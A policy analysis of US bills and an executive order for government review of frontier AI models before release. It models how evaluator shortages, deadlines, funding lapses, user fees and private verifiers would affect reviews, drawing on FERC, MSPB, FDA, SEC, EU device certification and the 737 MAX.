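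The administration met its deadline for the implementing framework, but as of early August it had not disclosed the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would begin using it, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. In a letter on 3 August, five Democratic senators asked officials how they decided to limit access to models. The senators argued that unpredictable restrictions might push customers towards Chinese models, and that a reliable process would need a law. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office, linked the letter to the government's treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI that summer.

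If the NSA were fully occupied, the order would let a developer release its model on schedule. The government might informally ask for a delay, as it did with GPT-5.6, but the voluntary scheme would not require one.

### Warner's 21 days and the Senate's 45

In July Warner introduced the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that would require developers to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release. The NSA would receive the weights and the software needed to run the model, so its evaluators could examine much more than a customer can. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, contrasts this requirement with the voluntary framework in the executive order.

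The bill doesn't require the developer to wait for an answer. A developer that gave access on time could release the model on day 22 even if no evaluator had started reviewing it. The NSA would share security guidance based on its tests, but the developer could decide whether to follow it.

A developer that failed to give access on time would owe at least $100,000 for each day its model was on the market without the NSA's guidance. The bill sets no deadline for that guidance, so if the NSA's evaluators were busy, a developer that gave access late could keep paying while it waited. Before suing, however, the government would have to give the developer seven days to withdraw the model and hand it over. The minimum fine comes to $36.5 million over a full year, which may be too little to matter much to a large AI company.

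A second bottleneck could appear before any tests begin. The bill defines a frontier model by its ability to do dangerous tasks well, and would set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board at NIST to develop a way to measure that ability. The board would have to meet within 120 days, but the bill sets no deadline for it to finish this work. Its members would include experts from outside government, and every member would need a Top Secret clearance. Developers could also contest whether they had to register a model.

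The bill would let critical infrastructure operators and independent researchers test models in a secure NSA facility. These outside testers could find problems that NSA staff had no time to look for, but someone would still have to supervise their access and act on what they found.

Warner later proposed a longer period of access. He and fellow Democrats Brian Schatz and Andy Kim introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act before the midterm elections, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. The bill centres on an AI Safety Board that would have 45 days' access to a model, long enough for a four-week test and two weeks of fixes. But access alone doesn't stop a release, so a board with no free evaluators would gain nothing from the longer period unless it could also make the developer wait.

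### The American AI Security Act

Gottheimer's bill comes closer to a licence. The Commerce Department would work with the Defense Department and the NSA to write rules for covered models. The NSA would then have 30 days to review a model. It could extend the review once, by another 30 days, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could release the model if the government missed the deadline, according to MeriTalk.

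Gottheimer argues that private testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. His bill therefore relies heavily on the NSA having enough evaluators. If the agency had too few, some of the most dangerous models could go on sale without government review.

An overworked NSA could avoid automatic approvals in several ways. It could use the 30-day extension for almost every model. The rules might also let it declare an application incomplete, so the Commerce Department's definition of a complete application could matter as much as the number of days. Or the NSA could answer on time with broad recommendations that would take the developer months to carry out. This would take evaluators very little time, and an application that would have been approved because of a missed deadline would instead get something like a refusal, which the developer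 would have to decide whether to fight.

The FRONTIER Act has a different kind of deadline, which applies after the government has stopped a model. The Commerce Secretary could suspend work that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, but a provisional order would expire after 45 days, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days unless renewed. If officials had too few evaluators to support that finding in time, the developer could resume work even though nobody had shown that the danger was gone.

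### Longer deadlines with too few evaluators

A longer review period helps evaluators find dangers in the models they test, but it also keeps them busy for longer, so they have less time for other models. We can estimate the balance with the Erlang B formula, which applies when an applicant that finds every team busy leaves instead of waiting. If 20 models arrive each year and a team spends *T* days on each, the workload is *a* = 20*T*/365 teams. With *c* teams, the probability that a model finds all of them busy is

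*B* = (*a*^*c* / *c*!) / (1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*^*c*/*c*!)

The table assumes that such a model goes on sale untested, and that evaluators find a danger once every 30 days on average in the models they do test. The first column assumes that evaluators use all the time each proposal allows.

| Days on each model | Proposal | Untested with three teams | Dangerous models found, three teams | Dangerous models found, six teams |
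|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | Warner's July bill | 8% | 46% | 50% |
| 30 | June order; American AI Security Act without an extension | 16% | 53% | 63% |
| 45 | AI Safety Board bill | 28% | 56% | 76% |
| 60 | American AI Security Act with an extension | 38% | 54% | 81% |
| 90 | Draft of the June order | 52% | 45% | 77% |

With three teams, going from 30 days to 60 barely helps, because evaluators find more dangers in the models they test but leave more models untested, and the two effects nearly cancel out. A 90-day period is worse than either. With six teams, the longer period helps a lot. At 60 days, doubling the number of teams raises the share of dangerous models found from 54% to 81%.

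These figures somewhat overstate the drawbacks of long periods. A sensible agency would give a late-starting model whatever days were left, or stop testing one that looked safe and start another. It could also give the strongest models more time. But these choices require managers to judge a model's danger before anyone has tested it properly, and companies would argue that their own model was the safe one.

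The proposals also differ on what happens if a danger is found. Under the executive order or Warner's July bill, the developer could still release the model. Under the American AI Security Act, it would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations first.

### Choosing what silence should mean

When the deadline passes before anyone has examined a model, the default decision can rest only on what people knew beforehand. The earlier rule for refusing a model also applies to this default. Automatic refusal makes sense if the probability of danger is greater than *D*/(*D* + *L*), and automatic approval makes sense otherwise, where *D* is the loss from holding back a safe model and *L* is the harm from approving a dangerous one.

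Suppose an untested model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If *L* is 99 times *D*, the threshold is 1%, and developers should have to wait. If *L* is only five times *D*, the threshold is about 17%, and letting them proceed does less expected harm. People who think a dangerous model could cause a catastrophe should therefore be very reluctant to support automatic release, even with a long deadline, while those who think most harms would be modest and reversible could reasonably prefer automatic release.

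This calculation treats delay too simply, since a model held for six months loses more value than one held for six days. A law could require developers to wait until a deadline, then send any undecided case to a senior official or a judge. That would stop a file from sitting unopened for a year, but the person deciding would have less technical knowledge than the regulator's staff.

Congress could also pay for more staff along with the reviews. In December 2024 Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which would have created an office to review frontier models before deployment. Eight named agencies would each have had to lend the office at least one employee for a year or more, and it could have hired up to 50 people outside the ordinary federal rules on appointments and pay. With all these positions filled,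 the office would have had at least 58 staff, compared with the 33 that CAISI's fiscal 2026 budget could support.

When the deadline passes, the law could instead allow a limited release, like that of Mythos 5 in June. The developer could sell the model to vetted companies while evaluators finished their tests. This would work only for models that stay on the developer's servers, not for those whose weights the developer publishes.

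## What funding cuts, hiring freezes and vacant posts did to other regulators

Sudden staff losses are better evidence of how staffing affects decisions than comparisons between large and small agencies, which usually differ in many other ways. When an agency loses staff, the applications already waiting there don't become easier or harder, so if decisions then slow down or change, the loss is a likely cause. In one of the clearest cases, the agency lost a single person.

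### One vacancy at the energy commission

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves interstate gas pipelines, has five seats and needs three commissioners to act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Loss of Quorum at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2017), two Republicans left in 2015 and 2016 and President Obama did not nominate replacements. In January 2017 President Trump replaced Norman Bay as chairman with another commissioner. Bay then resigned, leaving two commissioners and about 1,500 staff.

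In the five weeks before Bay left on 3 February, FERC approved seven pipelines that could carry more than seven billion cubic feet of gas a day, according to Daily Energy Insider's *FERC certificated seven natural gas pipeline projects before loss of quorum* (2017). Without a quorum, it could approve none for the next six months, while 33 applications and 20 projects at an earlier stage waited. The contrast slightly exaggerates the effect of losing the quorum, because the commissioners hurried out a batch of orders on Bay's last day, Kuckro (2017) reported in *FERC pushes through pipeline approvals, awaits new chair*.

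FERC's staff kept working while the commission lacked a quorum and could not vote. Its *Staff Activities During the No-Quorum Period* (2017) lists four final environmental impact statements and 21 shorter assessments for pipelines. FERC regained its quorum on 10 August and approved the $2.2 billion Nexus pipeline 15 days later. By mid-October it had issued more than 200 orders of all kinds and voted on about five billion cubic feet a day of new pipeline capacity. In *Chairman Neil Chatterjee Statement* (2017), the new chairman credited this speed to work done during the no-quorum period.

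The vacancy delayed finished applications by as much as 187 days but probably delayed unfinished ones little, since a large pipeline review already took up to 18 months. A halt of the same length in AI approvals would leave the best public model about seven points lower on Epoch AI's index than it would otherwise be (14 points a year × 187/365), even if every evaluator stayed at work.

With energy prices, the vacancy threatened to have the opposite effect, because some new electricity rates take effect 60 days after a company files them unless FERC intervenes. Without a quorum, customers would have had no right to a refund, and objectors could not have appealed. FERC's *Order Delegating Further Authority to Staff in Absence of Quorum* (2017), which the commissioners issued on their last day with a quorum, let senior staff suspend new rates or make them refundable. Staff issued 200 orders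 under this and their other temporary powers. An AI licensing law could similarly let a senior evaluator impose a temporary hold when nobody has the authority to make a final decision.

FERC's commissioners did not let staff decide objections to pipelines the agency had already approved. Staff could only postpone those decisions, so landowners who opposed the pipelines approved in early 2017 also had to wait for a quorum.

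### Five years without a quorum at the merit board

The Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) hears appeals from federal employees against dismissals and other penalties. An administrative judge decides first, and either side can then ask the board's members to review the decision. From January 2017 to March 2022, the board had too few members to vote. The judges kept working, but MSPB's *Lack of Quorum and the Inherited Inventory* reports that 3,793 cases piled up at the board's headquarters, which works out to about 61 a month.

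One board member stayed until early 2019 and reviewed cases alone, but his votes lapsed when he left. Government Executive (2022) reported that back pay kept accruing in the undecided cases, so agencies could face large bills if they lost. Some employees could appeal elsewhere, but an agency that disagreed with a judge could appeal only to the board.

The new board decided about 75 cases a month in its first seven months, 125 a month in fiscal 2023 and 195 a month in fiscal 2024. It prioritized cases that would settle many others, as well as many of the oldest cases. Half the inherited cases were still waiting after 18 months, and nine remained after three years. Even that recovery required the board to decide about 130 cases a month overall, roughly twice the rate at which cases had accumulated.

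The board lost its quorum again for most of 2025, after Trump fired one of its members. According to the Partnership for Public Service's *The Merit Systems Protection Board 101*, this time it also received about four times the usual number of appeals, 20,335 in fiscal 2025, mainly because the administration was dismissing so many federal employees. The delays that followed are therefore poor evidence of the effect of the vacancy alone.

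A second member joined the board in October 2025, giving it a quorum unless one of the two had a conflict of interest. Bloomberg Government's *Workers Stymied as Civil Service Board Punts Complaints* (2026) found such conflicts in about 40% of employees' appeals against judges' decisions. In those cases, the judge's decision automatically stood without a review, whereas the lack of a quorum between 2017 and 2022 had left cases waiting.

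In 2024 the board granted 17% of petitions for review. If a full board had granted petitions at the same rate in the roughly 140 cases in which a member stepped aside, it might have changed about 24 decisions that were left standing. The board's spokesman said many of these cases came from the 2025 backlog and that recusals would become less common. A small AI licensing board could have the same problem if a member had worked for OpenAI or Anthropic.

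### The FDA after the 2025 layoffs

On 27 March 2025 the Health Secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced that the FDA would cut about 18% of its workforce, or some 3,500 people. BioCentury's *FDA hit by massive cuts* (2025) reported that a small group had planned the cuts without the heads of the agency's review centres. Current and former senior officials expected drug reviews to slow.

FDA commissioner Marty Makary said that the layoffs had affected no scientists or reviewers, according to FDA Law Blog's *Reports Document FDA Review Delays* (2025). But the FDA, like the NRC, lost many specialists without firing them. By January 2026 it was saying that it had lost a fifth of its review staff during 2025, as Gingery (2026) reported in *US FDA Says One-Fifth Of Review Staff Lost In 2025*.

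The table shows what happened to decisions. The figures on missed dates and rejections come from the investment bank RBC Capital Markets, as reported by Becker's Hospital Review in *FDA drug delays rise in Q3* (2025) and by PharmaVoice (2025). The yearly totals come from BioSpace's *Deep dive* (2026), and the half-year totals from its *Despite chaos and churn, FDA decisions hold mostly steady in H1 2026* (2026).

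| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Missed review dates | 4% on average | 11% in the third quarter of 2025 |
| Rejections | 10% on average | 15% in the third quarter of 2025 |
| New kinds of drug approved in a year | 59 in 2024 | 56 in 2025 |
| All decisions in the first half of the year | 85 in 2025 | 79 in 2026 |
| New kinds of drug approved in the first half of the year | 19 in 2025 | 26 in 2026 |

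These are small changes for an agency that had lost a fifth of its reviewers. At about 42 decisions a quarter, an 11% miss rate means about five late decisions instead of two. The fall from 85 decisions to 79 could easily be due to chance.

BioSpace's *6 FDA Decisions To Watch in Q1 2026* (2026) cites a more alarming figure from RBC, that the FDA met its deadline only about 75% of the time in the second half of 2025. This figure probably counts only on-time approvals, though on-time rejections also meet the deadline. In the third quarter, the FDA approved 73% of applications, rejected 15% and missed its date on 11%.

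Other counts look better for the agency. In *It's About Time*, Silverman and Pham (2026) found that the FDA met nearly all its deadlines for novel products in 2025. The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses* (2026) summarises an Endpoints News analysis that reached the same conclusion for 53 new drugs. But that analysis covered only drugs that the FDA had approved by the end of the year, so it left out any still awaiting a decision. Four of the applications due for a decision in late 2025 were still pending in January. At least one of those delays began when the company sent more data, which gave the FDA a new target date.

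The 2025 figures are also too early to show the full effect of the layoffs. A standard review takes about ten months, so much of the work behind decisions in early 2025 was done before the layoffs. One regulatory consultant told BioSpace that staff may also have rushed to finish their files that spring because they feared for their jobs. He blamed the slightly lower output in early 2026 partly on the previous year's upheaval and partly on bad management. Changes of leadership could also explain some of it.

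Even so, the results don't fit the older estimate by Carpenter, Chernew and Smith that every 100 additional staff shortened reviews by 3.3 months. The FDA lost a fifth of its review staff, many hundreds of people, but reviews did not take years longer. The FDA may have had some slack, or the remaining reviewers may have put applications with deadlines ahead of other work. In its report on fiscal 2025, the FDA said it could still meet 26 of 30 procedural goals, which cover tasks such as holding meetings with companies on time.

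FDA reviewers may also have checked drugs less thoroughly, and safety problems can take years to appear. A stock analyst told BioSpace that turnover among the agency's leaders had made its decisions less consistent. In February 2026, for instance, the FDA refused to review Moderna's new flu vaccine, then quickly reversed that decision.

### Two agencies in the 2025 shutdown

The federal government shut down from 1 October to 12 November 2025 because Congress had not passed a spending law. The FDA kept most of its staff at work and used fees from earlier years to continue reviewing applications it already had. But it had no authority to collect new fees, so for 43 days it could not accept new drug applications that required one.

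During the shutdown, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which reviews companies' filings before they sell shares to the public, sent home about nine in ten of its staff. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company's registration takes effect 20 days after filing unless the SEC stops it. Companies normally add a clause suspending this 20-day period so that they can answer the SEC's questions and choose the day of the sale, but during the shutdown they could leave the clause out. On 9 October the SEC made this easier by letting them omit the share price from the filing, and Navan, a travel software company, went public this way at the end of the month.

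The SEC sent nearly all its staff home but let companies proceed, while the agency that kept most of its staff stopped taking new applications. Investors may have lost less protection than this suggests, because SEC staff had probably read earlier drafts from many of the companies, and the companies remained liable for false statements. A developer that releases a dangerous model would also be liable, but a lawsuit can compensate a shareholder more easily than it can undo a biological attack.

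The AI bills before Congress divide in the same way. If a 43-day shutdown stopped evaluators' work, a developer would have to wait under the MONITOR Act, but the American AI Security Act's 30-day review period could expire before anyone started the review. The NSA would probably keep many of its evaluators working during a shutdown for national security reasons, so the risk would be greater if Congress gave the reviews to a civilian agency.

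### How funding fights reach an agency

Congress is supposed to pass spending laws before each fiscal year begins on 1 October. When it misses the date, the Antideficiency Act forbids agencies to continue most of their work, except where stopping would endanger life or property. Charging companies for reviews doesn't fully protect an agency from a shutdown. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission recovers its whole cost from the energy industry, but the money goes to the Treasury and Congress still decides how much the commission can spend.

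More often, Congress passes a continuing resolution, which extends the previous year's funding for weeks or months and usually bars agencies from starting new programmes. Suppose an AI testing agency expects its budget to rise from $10 million to $27 million, as the administration proposed for CAISI, but Congress passes a continuing resolution for the first six months. The agency can spend only $5 million in those months. If Congress then approves the full amount, the agency has $22 million for the remaining six months and must spend more than four times as fast. It can't sensibly hire more evaluators in the autumn, because the extra money may never arrive.

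A hiring freeze can shrink an agency even if its budget stays the same. Trump froze most civilian hiring on his first day back in office in January 2025 and kept the freeze until October. He also ordered agencies to plan on hiring no more than one person for every four who left. An agency that relies on short tours of duty would lose staff fastest. If it had 33 evaluators on two-year tours, as in the earlier example, it would have about 17 after a one-year freeze, or about 21 after a year under the one-for-four rule.

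Vacant leadership posts do the most damage at agencies that decide by vote. An agency with a single head can usually keep issuing decisions under an acting official, as the FDA has done. By mid-2026 acting directors were running both of its main review centres, and each was the sixth person in the post since January 2025. Such officials may spend much of their time learning the job. In December the FDA returned to an acting commissioner, Sara Brenner, who had helped to plan the 2025 layoffs. Gardner (2026), in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*, reported that some analysts doubted the agency would have a permanent commissioner again during Trump's term. An AI agency with a single head would therefore be less likely to stop issuing decisions altogether, though the President could put pressure on one person more easily than on a board.

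Pay caps set by Congress take longer to have an effect. Each time industry salaries rise, the agency finds it harder to replace specialists who leave.

### Who wants the cuts

Companies that need an agency's permission usually want it to function. Fortune (2017) reported that 13 industry groups, including the American Petroleum Institute, signed a letter of concern when FERC was about to lose its quorum. Some environmental groups welcomed the vacancy, though they had not caused it. Jeff Tittel, who ran the Sierra Club's New Jersey chapter, was pleased that nobody would be able to approve what he called "dangerous and destructive pipelines".

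Agencies that mainly investigate people have different opponents. In 2022 Congress gave the Internal Revenue Service about $80 billion in extra funding over ten years. Republicans in Congress then fought to take much of it back, largely because they wanted fewer audits. In April 2025 the Trump administration tried to dismiss about 1,500 of the 1,700 employees of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices banks and lenders. Fewer staff at either agency would mean less enforcement, which the people seeking the cuts generally wanted.

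The FDA layoffs fit neither pattern. They were part of a general effort to shrink the government, and the administration did not say it wanted fewer new drugs. In June 2025 Makary announced a scheme to review some favoured drugs within one or two months. The motive for a cut therefore does not reliably predict its result. If an AI law made developers wait for approval, a president who cut the approving agency's staff to reduce regulation could delay more models.

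### How long recovery takes

FERC recovered within weeks because it needed only a new commissioner. Its analysts had stayed and had already finished much of the work. The merit board needed three years, mostly to clear old cases.

The FDA is a better guide to what happens after an agency loses its specialists. According to *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026), the agency's acting chief of staff said in June 2026 that it had secured about 600 of the 2,200 people it wanted to hire, and it still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November, almost 20 months after Kennedy announced the cuts. Many of the new employees would also need training before they could review a difficult application alone.

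The earlier queueing example gives a rough idea of what this would mean for AI. Suppose an agency with four teams can finish 32 reviews a year and receives 20 applications. It loses two teams for a year, which cuts its capacity to 16 reviews and leaves a backlog of four. Congress then restores the money, but the agency takes six months to hire replacements and another six to train them, and the backlog grows to eight. With all four teams, it clears the backlog in about eight months. The one-year cut has then caused delays for two years and eight months. If Congress had paid for only three teams, clearing the backlog would have taken two years.

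## Fees, private auditors and automated testing as extra capacity

If Congress doesn't pay for enough evaluators, an agency might still finish more reviews by charging developers fees, letting private organisations do some of the work, or having AI systems run more tests. Each could make reviews less reliable, as has happened at some regulators that charge fees or rely on private reviewers.

### How drug companies came to pay for reviewers

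In the late 1980s the FDA took 29 months on average to review a drug application, according to ASPE's *FDA User Fee Issue Brief* (2023). The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the agency charge companies for each application, each factory and each drug already on sale. The agency could spend the money only on drug reviews, and in return it accepted target dates for those reviews.

Congress meant these user fees to supplement the FDA's ordinary funding, not replace it, as the Congressional Research Service (2008) explains. The law therefore requires the agency to keep spending a minimum, inflation-adjusted amount of its ordinary funding on drug reviews. Otherwise Congress could have cut that funding by a dollar for every dollar of fees, leaving the FDA with no more reviewers than before.

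The table uses figures from GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2002). Priority drugs are those the FDA expects to improve significantly on existing treatments.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Staff on drug and biologic reviews | 1,277 in fiscal 1992 | 2,346 in fiscal 2000 |
| Median approval time, standard drugs | 27 months in 1993 | 14 months in 2001 |
| Median approval time, priority drugs | 21 months in 1993 | 6 months in 2001 |
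| Share of review costs paid by fees | 7% in fiscal 1993 | Nearly 50% in fiscal 2001 |
| Staff on all other FDA work | 7,736 in fiscal 1992 | 6,571 in fiscal 2000 |

The fees were not the only reason approvals became faster. According to the FDA, the median approval time had already fallen from 29 months in 1987 to 21 in 1991, before any company had paid a fee. GAO also groups drugs by the year the FDA approved them, so its 1993 figures include old applications from the backlog. For applications received in the first two years of the programme, the FDA reports a median of 17 months. A later FDA account puts the 1993 median for priority products at 13 months instead of 21, which would still mean the time halved over the following decade.

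The median approval time for the most novel standard drugs fell to a low of about 13 months in 1998, then rose to about 20 months in 2000, partly because more applications needed several rounds of review. This is a bad sign for AI approvals, because nearly every frontier model would be new to its evaluators.

Carpenter and colleagues estimated that every 100 extra staff shortened reviews by 3.3 months. They also found that the amount of funding seemed to affect review times much more than its source, so taxpayer funding could probably have shortened reviews by a similar amount. The staffing estimate can't hold for very large changes, though. The FDA added 1,069 review staff between fiscal 1992 and 2000, which at that rate would have shortened reviews by 35 months, longer than the average review took at the start.

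### A fee of $5 million per model

An AI agency that cost $100 million a year and received 20 applications would have to charge $5 million for each to cover its costs through fees. This is close to the $4,600,753 that the FDA charges for a drug application with clinical data in fiscal 2027, according to its *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. Frontier developers could easily afford it. The FRONTIER Act counts a developer as "large" only if it has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and $5 million is 0.5% of that.

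Relying on application fees would make the agency's income unstable. If developers filed 15 applications instead of 20, the agency would lose $25 million but have the same salaries to pay. The FDA reduces this problem by aiming to collect 80% of its fee revenue from annual charges on approved drugs and only 20% from applications. In fiscal 2024, application fees came in 25% below the estimate, but total fees were only 0.12% short, according to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress*. With the same split, an AI agency would charge $1 million per application and raise the other $80 million from annual charges on developers. Losing five applications would then cost the agency $5 million.

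The agency would still have to find people to hire. In fiscal 2025 the FDA's main drug centre had four new reviewer posts to handle growth in applications and had filled one by the end of the year. Over the same year, the FDA's unspent drug fees rose from $297 million to $414 million.

Even while the FDA was expanding in the 1990s, its review staff grew by only about 7% a year. At that rate, an AI agency with 33 people would need more than 25 years to reach the 220 that $100 million could support. A new agency can grow faster, as UK AISI did, but it would face the same problems with pay, clearances and conflicts of interest that make recruitment hard at CAISI.

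### Do fees make reviewers lenient?

The evidence on drug safety is mixed. GAO found that companies later withdrew 1.56% of the drugs approved from 1993 to 1996 for safety reasons, compared with 5.34% of those approved from 1997 to 2000. But the rate rose only from 3.10% in the eight years before the fees to 3.47% in the eight years after. If the FDA approved 250 drugs in each period, that would be a difference of about one drug. The FDA argued that there had been no real increase. GAO acknowledged the small numbers but stood by its analysis.

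Public Citizen, a consumer group, was more worried. *GAO Report Backs Link Between Drug User Fees and Higher Rate of Drug Withdrawals* (Lurie, 2002) cited the group's 1998 survey, in which FDA reviewers reported opposing 27 drugs that the agency had approved in the previous three years. The reviewers may have been wrong about some of these drugs, but the survey suggests managers were overruling them fairly often.

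The FDA's review deadlines may have done more harm than its industry funding. Carpenter, whose work linked the deadlines to safety problems, wanted Congress to give the FDA more money for staff and focus less on speed alone, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). Wolfe (2014), of Public Citizen, also thought the effects came from the changes in law and attitudes that accompanied industry funding as well as from the funding itself. An AI law could charge fees without copying the FDA's deadlines.

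Companies can also gain influence by negotiating the terms of the fees with the agency. An investigation by POGO, a government watchdog group, quotes one critic who said the system had tilted the FDA towards protecting industry's interests. It also quotes David Kessler, who helped establish the fees as commissioner. He said the agency was stronger "on balance" but warned of subtle biases.

Meeting some of the commitments in these agreements takes up the time of the reviewers the fees pay for. In fiscal 2001 the FDA scheduled 1,361 meetings with companies, and reviewers estimated that a comprehensive meeting took between 125 and 545 hours of staff time. At the upper end, five such meetings would take more staff time than a 46-day review of an AI model by ten evaluators.

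Some evidence about favouritism is reassuring. Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004) studied 766 new drugs in *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* and concluded that large companies got faster approvals mainly because reviewers knew them better and because the companies were often early to develop drugs for a disease.

However, an AI agency would depend on fees from far fewer companies than the FDA, which collected annual fees on 2,781 drug products in fiscal 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic built 19 of the 24 near-frontier models in Epoch AI's table, so they might pay about four-fifths of any fees charged per model. If one of them stopped releasing models for six months because of a safety problem, the agency would lose income just when it needed evaluators to investigate.

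An agency that collects fees still depends on Congress. The FDA's authority to collect them expires in September 2027 unless Congress renews it. BIO (2026), a biotechnology trade group, says that approaching deadlines in past renewal cycles led to layoff notices for thousands of reviewers. It warns that experienced people may leave before Congress acts.

The FDA's other work also suffered. Between fiscal 1992 and 2000, staff outside drug reviews fell by 15%, partly because the agency diverted money to meet the minimum-spending rule. If fees could pay only for licensing reviews, CAISI might similarly lose staff who write standards or test Chinese models.

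### Private verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The government could license private organisations to do evaluations instead of hiring hundreds of evaluators itself. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would do this for "very large" developers, which have had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI in the past three years. Each developer would hire an independent verification organisation to assess whether its safety framework, risk monitoring and safeguards were adequate. The verifier would report to the developer and the Commerce Department at least every six months, and would have 72 hours to refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary.

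The workload would depend more on the number of companies than on the number of models. Five very large developers would need at least ten reports a year, whether they released five models or 50. This would avoid much of the queue that licensing each model could create. But it would give much less assurance about any particular model, because a developer could release one between reports without waiting for a verifier.

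The bill would also require annual audits of a larger group of developers, including those that had spent at least $1 billion on AI. The auditors would check whether a company had followed its own framework, a narrower question than whether the framework was good enough.

State law requires less outside review. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors but doesn't require an audit. Legislators had removed an audit requirement that would have started in 2030, two years after Illinois's. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, according to Trahan's office, Obernolte and Trahan's wider package would replace the frontier safety laws of California, Illinois and New York with federal rules.

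Under the FRONTIER Act, a shortage of verifiers would delay safety assessments but not model releases. Very large developers would have to hire a verifier starting one year after the Commerce Department first licensed one "with capacity to accept an engagement". If nobody qualified, developers could continue without one. But a single verifier with room for one client would start the one-year period for every very large developer. A company that still couldn't find a verifier when the year ended might face a fine of up to $1 million a day, so it would probably ask Congress for more time or press the department to license more verifiers.

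The Commerce Department would still need its own experts. Before licensing a verifier, officials would have to judge whether its test methods were adequate and whether it was independent of the AI industry. The bill would require large developers to pay registration fees, but those would cover only the cost of registration, so Congress would have to fund these experts separately.

Supporters of private auditing expect the market to supply the capacity that regulators lack. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that private specialists have greater capacity. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, wants verifiers to compete and to be accountable for real-world outcomes.

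The bill doesn't make licensed verifiers fully accountable, though. They would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm except in cases of wilful misconduct, and the main punishment for bad work would be losing their licence. If there were only three verifiers, revoking one licence might remove a third of the country's capacity, so officials would hesitate to do it.

Gottheimer's objection that outside testers lack the capacity and clearances to replace government reviews is largely right for now. Private firms can pay more than CAISI, so they might recruit people who would never take a government job. But they would also compete with CAISI for evaluators, and anyone they hired from CAISI would not add to the total number of evaluators. The main obstacle with clearances is the time they take to get, since many employees of defence contractors already have them. The government could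 keep the classified tests and leave the rest to private firms, but a developer might then have to wait for both.

### Europe's shortage of device certifiers

In the European Union, private "notified bodies" certify most medical devices that carry significant risk. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. This system lost public trust after 2010, when it emerged that PIP, a French company, had filled breast implants with industrial silicone. A German notified body had certified the company's quality system.

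In 2017 the EU adopted stricter rules. Every notified body had to qualify again, and manufacturers needed new certificates even for devices they had sold for years. When the rules for most devices took effect in May 2021, only about 20 bodies had qualified. By October 2022 manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications under the new rules, but notified bodies had issued only 1,990 certificates.

Many manufacturers added to the delay by applying late or sending incomplete files. But private certifiers also needed scarce specialists, and national authorities and the European Commission had to assess each certifier before it could start work. There were too few officials to do this, which contributed to the shortage of certifiers.

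In March 2023 the EU postponed the deadline for older devices from May 2024 to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on risk, because it feared that hospitals would lose devices they needed. This let manufacturers keep selling products that nobody had reviewed under the stricter rules.

An AI verification law could easily end the same way. If Congress required verification before enough organisations could provide it, companies would have a strong argument for postponement. The FRONTIER Act avoids part of this problem by tying its start date to the first available verifier, but it could still take effect too early if the second and third verifiers took much longer to qualify.

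### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Amodei's model for his AI proposal, lets aircraft manufacturers' own employees do much of its certification work. About 1,500 Boeing employees could act on the agency's behalf, overseen by an FAA office of roughly 40 people. The FAA could not have certified Boeing's aircraft nearly as fast with only its own staff.

The 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the nose down in response to a single sensor. During development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful, but key FAA officials didn't fully understand the change. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA at first delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 had delegated 79 of 91. The software contributed to crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 that killed 346 people, and U.S. airlines could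 not fly the aircraft with passengers for about 20 months.

More FAA staff might have caught the problem, but only if they had known what to look for. The people with the most relevant knowledge worked for the company seeking approval. In a 2016 Boeing survey, which congressional investigators later published, 39% of the delegated employees who responded said they had experienced undue pressure.

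Delegation had also worked well for a long time, and American airlines had become extremely safe while the FAA relied on it. In 2020 Congress kept the system but tightened the FAA's control over the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and limited what the agency could delegate on new safety-critical features. This suggests that an AI developer could run routine tests under supervision but should not decide whether a new ability is dangerous.

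The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would be more independent than Boeing's employees, since they could not work for the developer. But the developer would still choose and pay them, so a strict verifier might lose clients. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested an alternative to this arrangement in a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported false readings just below the legal limit. For about half of the 473 factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

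An AI agency could collect verification fees from developers, assign the verifiers itself and have government evaluators repeat a few assessments. This would remove much of the verifiers' reason to be lenient while using the same number of reviewers. The effect might be smaller than in pollution auditing, because pollution is much easier to measure than the danger of an AI model. Repeating a test is also harder when experts disagree on the right test.

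### Letting AI systems do the testing

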